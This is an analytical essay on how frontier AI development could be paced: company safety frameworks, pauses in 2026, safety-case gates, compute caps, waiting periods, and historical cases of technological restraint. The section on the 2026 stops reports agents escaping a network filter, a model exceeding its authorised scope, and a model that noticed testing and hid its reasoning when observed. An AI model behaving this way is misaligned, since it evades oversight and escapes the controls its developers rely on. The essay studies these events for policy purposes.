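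These exceptions are easy to defend for a single company, because a cautious developer that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. They work badly when several companies adopt them. Suppose two companies a month apart have both adopted Anthropic's rule, and both find that their next models need safeguards they don't have. Both may continue, because the leader's one-month lead is not significant and the follower has no lead. The rule is least likely to stop anyone when the race is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

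*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky 2024) defends loose early frameworks. Karnofsky argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should try out imperfect rules and improve them with use, as they do with products. He suggests that critics look less at rigour than at how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually resolves the open questions it has listed. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. His argument is a good reason to publish a rough framework in 2023, but a company can also revise its rules by removing those that are hard to meet, and counting revisions won't show whether it has done so.

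Some of this staging is no longer voluntary. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, although each chooses its own thresholds. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for that law and keeps a separate policy of its own. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

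### The stops of 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

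OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed other work during the year:

| Work stopped or postponed | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models by reinforcement learning for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
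| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins at three organisations during misconfigured tests, disclosed on 30 July | Several weeks for the environments, according to its post of 31 August |
| Training, testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | An agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | No end date announced |
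| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Indefinite |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The reasons for OpenAI's September pause are not all certain. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, while OpenAI's own report gives the escape of 20 September as the trigger. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September.

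These stops refute the claim that AI companies never give up time for safety. But three of the six followed an incident, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to stop a company before one. Internal test results prompted the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is closer to how a threshold is supposed to work. The three stops that followed incidents are more like NASA's wait after Apollo 6, which ended once ground firings showed that the repairs worked. Two weeks might have been enough for OpenAI to check its repairs after the Hugging Face attack, but the company didn't publish a test that its training system had to pass before work resumed.

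Astra did go through a check before release, but the outcome is less reassuring. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that they were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards addressed the danger behind the rating, since most customers can't use Astra for advanced hacking. But those restrictions don't resolve the testers' doubt, which was about what the model might do by itself.

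Postponing a release also differs from slowing development. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can still use a withheld model in its own research, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer release delays as pacing. By that reasoning, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers but would have slowed frontier development only if OpenAI had also limited the model's use in research.

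### Safety cases or speed limits

Some proposals for binding rules would stop companies when they can't show that a model is safe, while others would slow them regardless. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that politicians may adopt a flawed version unless someone works this out.

Under Amodei's outline for legislation, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. The authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. There would also be a separate waiting period, even for a model that had caused no concern.

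#### Gates that depend on a safety case

To pass a safety-case gate, a company has to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors reject its argument, the company must stop until it has dealt with their objections. Rodriguez likes the logic because the delay lasts as long as the problem does, which may be years for a company with a serious fault but is almost no time for one with a good answer.

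In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a numerical version. Several assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. The project called this its best guess at the ideal system. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, for instance, the limit would push the company to withdraw the model, while a general slowdown would leave it in use.

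The proposed figure comes from an example in which development at full speed takes a year and a half to go from AI that automates all programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The project hopes that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for eighteen months would together have a 42 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If the slower pace stretched the period to three years, the same monthly limit would allow a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁸). A limit on monthly risk would therefore have to become stricter as development slowed, or it would lose most of its benefit.

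The project admits that the AI limit of 1 per cent a month is enormous compared with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the AI limit allows about 14,000 times the hourly risk, and the accident would be far worse.

Three months later Westover (2026), a member of the project, argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against relying on such gates for now, comparing this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a nearly dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before any gate closed. And China has less reason to believe companies that only promise to stop later than companies that slow down now.

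Some of this applies only to gates placed at release. Amodei would put one before training as well, and would count poor security as a reason not to start. Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to say yes, and their approval could make dangerous work look respectable. They might also treat companies unequally, or delay a safe model for too long. Safety cases have failed in other fields, as the Nimrod aircraft's did through complacency, but engineers can at least test a firewall or a fuel pipe.

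#### Caps on research computing

A direct limit avoids this judgement by restricting something auditors can count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the shares after an independent auditor had checked them. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 64 per cent and serving customers 19 per cent. A cap would shift computing towards customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid growth they expect once AI automates AI research, by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to arrange something more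 durable.

The weak point is sorting safety work from capabilities work. An experiment on making a model follow instructions may improve both safety and performance, so companies would have an incentive to call it safety work. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The August proposal's remedy is to require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the computing but share the benefit with its competitors.

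A cap also restricts computing rather than ability, and researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing. Rodriguez compares it to a limit on fuel, which works until somebody builds a more efficient engine. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant cap causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, although the delay would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research.

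#### Limits on measured ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity is a measure of the model itself that falls as the model gets better at predicting text, though nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to particular dangers, and misses improvements made after pretraining.

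Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. They think a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came next, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. They still consider the limit better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

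IFP, an American think tank, has suggested combining thresholds with limits on resources. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing and staff to other work, such as new uses of existing AI. This would postpone a slowdown until there was evidence that one was needed, but like any other threshold, it would need reliable tests.

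### How much time a waiting period would buy

A waiting period restricts how a company uses a new model rather than how it trains one. Amodei's legislative version would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better frontier model to improve future ones, and would let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. It may still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once it has decided that internal use is safe.

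The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a computer model of how AI could speed up AI research. Lifland gives the results for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate the effect for a third milestone, superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
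|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers don't stop during the wait. They go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research r times as fast as the one before. In a wait of w days with the old model, researchers do as much as they would have done in w/r days with the new one, so they lose

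w × (1 − 1/r)

days. With a 60-day wait and models that each speed up research by 25 per cent, they lose 12 days per generation. If each model doubled the speed, they would lose 30.

The wait also has a larger effect as generations come closer together. If a new model were ready every 30 days, a 60-day wait would leave researchers two generations behind instead of one. This simplified example is not the project's model, but it shows why the rule delays the later milestones more than the earlier one. If the people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research are right, r stays close to 1 and the rule causes almost no delay.

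Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It is closer to Fermi's delayed neutrons, which could not stop the reaction but gave the physicists time to read their instruments and drop a control rod. A waiting period would have the same value if somebody studied the new model during the wait and could extend it when the results were bad, so the agency's power in Amodei's proposal may matter more than the number of days.

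The pace of research affects how long that wait should be. METR's evaluators estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a 60-day wait at the autumn pace covers about as much progress as a 120-day wait did a year earlier.

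#### The six-week pretraining delay

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of its training run would delay dangerous capabilities by even less, a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model understates the delay a little. The delay is short mainly because, again, research continues: Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, so its researchers can improve the training method before the run starts in January. Its next AI model will arrive later than planned but may be better than the November version would have been. Losing 2 to 3 days over six weeks is equivalent to research running about 5 to 7 per cent slower during that time.

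*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right. Six weeks could be half of a three-month lead, a large loss for one company, but the delay would hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model because the other companies carry on.

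The estimate also omits how Anthropic uses the time. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to safety and other work, and is moving more than 100 others. The company now requires its most sensitive models to run on computer clusters with tightly restricted access. If these restrictions prevent a theft, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days.

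#### How far to trust the estimates

All these figures come from a model, and nobody can check them against past waiting periods because there haven't been any. Lifland describes his results as medians of wide ranges, and his 60-to-90-day case generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could use minor updates immediately would lose less time. The model's inputs include the project's own judgements about how quickly AI will speed up research. Gould and Bostock's run uses the same model, so it is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence.

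The general result is more secure than the exact numbers. If researchers can keep working with a model that is almost as good, a 60-day wait will usually delay progress by much less than 60 days. Gould and Bostock therefore doubt that Amodei's proposals would gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September. To gain that much time, governments would need a much longer wait or an additional limit. Westover suggests a wait of six months, and the August proposal was for nine.

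### What the companies have borrowed

Testing between steps is the older practice that AI companies have copied most fully. They have been less successful at limiting the size of each step. Fermi knew roughly what another layer of graphite and uranium would add, but a company may finish a training run and find the model more capable than expected. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a written plan for that case. Anthropic's fourfold rule of 2023 usefully limited how much computing could increase between tests, but it could not limit how much ability the model gained.

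The 14-day wait resembles a pause between dosing the first and second volunteers, which the TGN1412 trial lacked. Doctors running a drug trial know which reactions to look for and roughly when they should appear, but Anthropic has no comparable reason to think that a fault in a model will show within 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

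AI developers mostly lack written conditions for proceeding. Anthropic wrote that it had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training its next model. Unless it publishes that standard, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic has met it or lowered it.

No one outside the companies can order them to stop. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' risk reports have often been revealing and sometimes embarrassing, but he can't see how to write a legal requirement that an unwilling company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Larsen and Dean's audited record of computing would help with part of this problem whichever design governments choose. An auditor can't enforce a cap without knowing what the chips are doing, and a safety case for one training run gives little assurance if the company can start another, unrecorded run.

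## Whether useful technologies have been deliberately slowed

A common objection to binding limits on AI is that people have never held back a useful technology for long. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, makes a careful version of this argument. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), he uses the term "containment problem" for the way technologies spread to more and more people, who adapt them in ways no inventor can foresee. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said his research had turned up few examples of people saying no to a technology.

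Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had already argued the opposite in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that she thinks people have slowed drastically over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than most people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to stop penicillin, so the delay shows that a valuable technology can sit unused, but not that anyone can hold one back on purpose.

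In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, which first appeared as Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are restrained because abandoned plans get much less attention than new weapons. Historians may also conclude that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers gave it up because of its risks. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more study.

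### What counts as restraint

A case is evidence against the inevitability of technology only if the technology was feasible, someone stood to gain from it, and people held back for some reason other than cost. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also requires the reason to be a harm that would not fall directly on whoever gave the technology up. That makes its cases more relevant to AI, where much of the danger falls on people outside the companies developing it.

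Several of Maas's examples do not meet these conditions. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb had little military use. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to the masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. Mechanised sawmills are a better example. They were profitable, but English investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

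### American nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", according to UBC's *Sources to Nuclear is not the Solution* (2024). In 1973 the commission still expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20 per cent.

Local campaigners stopped a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964. Safety rules then multiplied, especially in the 1970s. No US power reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, when the first of two new units started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

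In the nuclear part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates what the country gave up. He takes $150 as the cost of a megawatt-hour from a new American plant, of which construction makes up about 80 per cent. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. At Korean construction costs, a megawatt-hour would cost

(0.2 × $150) + (0.8 × $150)/4 = $60

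Heninger estimates that this is about $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal and similar to natural gas. If such plants replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, they would save $16 billion a year, about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on power. If they replaced gas, the direct saving would be close to zero.

Economics explains much of the halt. Demand for electricity grew far more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Interest rates also rose, which made reactors more expensive because most of the money is spent before a plant earns any. Power companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. New orders stopped in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

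### Geoengineering field trials

Stratospheric aerosol injection would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight into space. The idea is physically plausible because volcanoes do something similar. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that geoengineering would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year on balance.

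Much of the restraint on solar geoengineering research came from scientists themselves. Before 2006 most of them regarded the subject as taboo, and they published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an essay in favour of research, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. Outdoor trials remained much harder to carry out. In 2012 British researchers called off a plan to spray water from a hose hanging from a balloon, after protests and a dispute over a patent. A Harvard group wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it gave up a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and it ended the project in 2024.

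Cost can't explain why large countries hold back. Heninger thinks they do so because they lack evidence that the method is safe, and opponents have prevented the trials that might supply it. The lack of field trials also weakens his estimate of the value forgone, because his view that the method's risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming remains a judgement.

The restraint may also be ending. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes growing interest in an emergency remedy as temperatures pass the 1.5-degree threshold for months at a time. In 2025 a British government agency funded several small outdoor experiments. The taboo among scientists had never bound everyone. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s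 Thermostat*.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Dozens of countries later outlawed human reproductive cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although the United States never passed a federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005.

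Grace finds it striking that countries abstained from cloning and genetically altering people without an explicit agreement, although she thinks either would have made them more competitive. That advantage is doubtful. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait more than twenty years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not become a physicist. Some infertile couples might have paid for cloning, but most could use donated eggs or sperm. Nobody has a good estimate of the value forgone, but it was probably small.

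The method was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. Yet the rules for animals are looser, and companies sell cloned dogs to bereaved owners and polo teams ride cloned ponies. Animal breeders accept failures that almost nobody would accept in children. An ethical objection therefore kept the technique from being tried on people, but the objection was unusually strong and demand was unusually weak.

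### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the US government paid most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner at Boeing, and airlines reserved more than a hundred. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react to the sonic booms. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Campaigners objected to the noise, and scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer. The Senate voted 51–46 to stop the funding in March 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

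Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried about a hundred passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours, around four hours less than a subsonic flight. It flew from 1976 to 2003, and only the two countries' own airlines bought it. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, before the American ban took effect and before oil prices jumped. Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. For a traveller who valued an hour at $100, the time saved was worth $400, which was less than the extra fare.

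The ban on supersonic flight over land still mattered, because it closed the busiest routes inside America to any quieter or cheaper successor. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it. Whether airlines can make money from such flights will show whether the ban was holding back something valuable or economics was the main obstacle.

| Technology | Value forgone | Who restrained it | For how long | Does economics explain it as well? |
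|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | About $16 billion a year if it replaced coal, little if it replaced gas, plus lives | Regulators, local campaigners, some states | No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023 | To a large extent |
| Geoengineering trials | Up to $10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century if it works; about $10 billion for one large country | Climate scientists, environmental and indigenous groups | Since the 1970s, weakening since 2006 | Not the cost, but one country's gain is modest |
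| Human reproductive cloning | Unknown, probably small | Governments and scientists | Since 1997 | Partly, because demand is weak |
| Supersonic airliners | Unknown; about four hours per Atlantic crossing | US Congress, aviation regulators, campaigners | US funding ended in 1971; overland ban from 1973 | Mostly |

### How researchers chose the cases

AI Impacts looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then picks "a promising potential example" to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but, like Vermeer's selection, it can't give a base rate, because it leaves out technologies that people feared and built anyway. If all of Maas's 160 candidates were genuine, they would make up 80 per cent of the total if there had been 200 tempting and dangerous technologies, but only 1 per cent if there had been 16,000.

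There are also far fewer well-studied cases than listed ones. AI Impacts has investigated three of the cases in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists airships, fracking and recreational drugs among the cases it considers plausible but has not examined.

### Gains from AI compared with gains from reactors

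AI might be worth far more to its builders than any of these technologies. Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that the cases AI Impacts studied also involved very large sums, in some years more than the roughly $100 billion then going into AI. Companies now spend several times that on AI, though.

Korzekwa sees a more serious problem, which is that much of the benefit of these technologies would have gone to people other than their developers. If testing covid vaccines a month faster had saved thousands of lives, patients would have received most of the benefit, and Pfizer might have earned little more. Most of the gain from geoengineering would go to countries other than the one that paid for it. An AI company can charge for its model, and Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.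 Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure to develop AI. France gained no power over Germany by keeping its reactors when Germany gave them up, but a country that gave up advanced AI might fear that its rivals would gain power over it.

Restraint would have to work better for AI than it did for nuclear reactors. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants carry about twice the risk of one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, rules that stopped nine out of ten developers might still fail. It is also easier to notice someone building a reactor than to tell whether a data centre is training a model or updating a search engine.

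Heninger gives reasons not to treat AI as a complete exception. Politicians have only developers' promises about what AI will deliver, and Strauss once made similar promises about nuclear power. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger also argues that regulators could concentrate on the few companies that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Since 2023, though, the promise of AI has become harder to dismiss because customers are already paying for it.

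### What holding back nuclear power cost

People who support restraint have to account for the harm it does. The United States burned more coal and gas in place of the reactors it didn't build. Heninger uses estimates of about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity for coal, mostly from air pollution, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Most of the nuclear deaths came from the evacuation around Fukushima after the 2011 accident. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation there. At these rates, generating a fifth of American electricity, 800 terawatt-hours a year, would cause about 20,000 deaths a year with coal, 2,400 with gas or 24 with nuclear power.

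The coal figure describes the past better than the present. A 2023 study in *Science* led by Lucas Henneman linked American coal plants to more than 43,000 deaths a year between 1999 and 2007 among people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for the over-65s. In 2020 it linked them to about 1,600. That is roughly 21 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power in the earlier period and 2 in 2020, after power companies had fitted better filters and closed many of the dirtiest plants. The reactors America didn't build in the 1980s would therefore have saved far more lives per unit of electricity than new ones would today.

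Germany offers a more direct measurement because it closed working nuclear plants. Heninger cites a study of the closure of about half the country's nuclear capacity, which estimated that it added $1.6 billion a year in running expenses, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths. Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. Some voters may have been willing to accept these losses to avoid a rare disaster, but many probably didn't know how large they were.

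#### How far regulation was to blame

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger blames regulators for much of this, particularly for changing the rules during construction, which could force builders to redo finished work. Korzekwa adds that regulators take the blame if they approve something that fails, but get little credit if it succeeds and face no penalty for refusing something good. No agency was held responsible for deaths caused by coal plants that ran in place of reactors.

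Some of the rules followed accidents. Fire rules became stricter after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited cables that controlled safety equipment. Researchers at MIT reported in 2020 that supervision and other indirect expenses caused more than half the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation prompted some of that work, but the researchers also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings, and that poor productivity on building sites contributed too.

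Vogtle's builders had an approved design and a licence before they began the main work in 2013. The two units still cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and their designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. South Korea also regulates reactors but builds them much more cheaply. It repeats standard designs and keeps experienced crews at work, though a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts suggests that some of its savings came from cutting corners.

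The two sides also disagree about radiation rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very small doses, and requires operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Korzekwa's impression is that most scientists don't support this model. However, a 2006 review by the US National Academies found the evidence consistent with it, although the effect of very small doses is hard to measure. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend the existing approach and object to weakening nuclear regulation for the sake of AI.

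AI has since become a reason to end the slowdown in nuclear power. Technology firms want reactors for their data centres, though the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities won't accept reactors if the communities carry all the risks. The firms' demand may test how much of the slowdown was due to regulation, since they can pay more than an ordinary power company and are asking for the rules to change.

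### Would progress jump after a pause?

Another objection is that a pause in AI could do harm when it ends, because progress that accumulated unused during the pause, called an overhang, could arrive suddenly. Suppose governments halted work on more capable AI for five years while chips went on improving. When the halt ended, companies could immediately train much larger models, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability than if progress had been steady.

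The argument assumes that the inputs keep improving at about the same rate during the pause, that the pause ends completely, and that money and talent return quickly. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys about 5.7 times (2^2.5) as much after a five-year pause. If the loss of AI customers slowed that to a halving every four years, the budget would buy 2.4 times as much. After a six-month pause at the original rate, it would buy only 1.2 times as much.

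#### Heninger's search

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for historical cases in which a technology grew steadily, paused for an outside reason, and then grew rapidly back to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of sudden technical progress, and concluded that there were no good examples.

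The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped with the war in 1939 and, apart from one record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose from 394 miles an hour to about 600 in just over two years. It didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Heninger notes that few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so engineers might have adopted the new engine sooner in a more important technology.

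Optical cables and particle accelerators also showed pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties within those fields caused the pauses. The United States did ban alcohol under Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. Heninger found no usable data on the cost of producing alcohol before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

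He offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave stricter rules behind, as the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments did. Investors and students move to other fields. The inputs may also improve more slowly, since AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, whereas racing drivers bought hardly any jet engines.

The search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only a technology that outsiders paused while its inputs improved could have shown an overhang, and Heninger found very few of those. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' blog also pointed out that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing, which will get cheaper anyway.

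#### The warship example

Another commenter proposed warships as an example. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Aircraft had improved greatly by then, which made carriers much more useful. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers and added more than twenty before the war ended.

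Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show catch-up growth for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. The timing also counts against an overhang. The limits had lapsed five years before the United States entered the war, and it built most of the carriers because it was fighting Japan, so it would probably have built many of them even if there had been no treaty.

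The example does show a danger that Heninger's graphs couldn't measure. A pause in AI might end because relations between countries had broken down, and governments would then resume work as fast as they could, when they were least willing to wait for safety tests. How a pause ends may matter more than how much computing power accumulates during it. The risk would be smaller if the pause covered chips as well as models, or if governments had agreed to lift it in steps.

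### Could the same happen with AI?

Some critics of an AI pause think only extreme measures could sustain one. Matthew Barnett, for example, has argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Heninger answers by imagining someone in 1978 who learns that America will complete almost no new nuclear plants for 45 years. That person might expect a war or a dictatorship, but the country remained a democracy and grew richer through other industries.

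Heninger's example shows that ordinary institutions can hold back a feasible technology for decades. It doesn't show that they could do so everywhere, because American rules didn't stop France, South Korea and China from building reactors. Human cloning comes closer to worldwide restraint, and no global enforcement body was needed, but few people wanted to clone humans. Heninger says that most of his evidence is for pauses of about fifty years and is much less useful for judging a permanent one.

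According to Maas, states and companies have found it easier to abandon a technology when it took a long time to develop, it made no money along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Whether AI would follow the earlier cases depends on the same conditions. AI models already make money, and several companies build them. Public dislike of AI has grown, but in the nuclear case rising costs and weak demand also helped stop construction.

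A researcher could calculate a base rate for restraint by listing the technologies that experts in 1970, for example, considered both valuable and dangerous, and counting how many had been built twenty or fifty years later. The researcher would also have to record how valuable each technology was to its potential developers, because an average that combined human cloning with microchips would provide little information about AI.

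## Races and arms control as precedents

People who want the United States to outpace China in AI often cite the Manhattan Project, which America began because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Their opponents cite the agreements that later limited parts of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The argument for speed

The case for racing has four premises:

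1. A rival is racing to develop the technology.
2. Whoever leads will gain a decisive advantage.
3. Moving faster doesn't add too much risk of disaster.
4. The winner will use its lead well.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners gave little evidence that the Chinese government was running such a programme. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". The Trump administration titled its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. That November the president compared the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project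 in urgency and ambition.

By September 2026, officials were stating the second premise in its strongest form. If China took the lead, Scott Bessent said, "nothing else would matter", a remark Aditya Sinha quotes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

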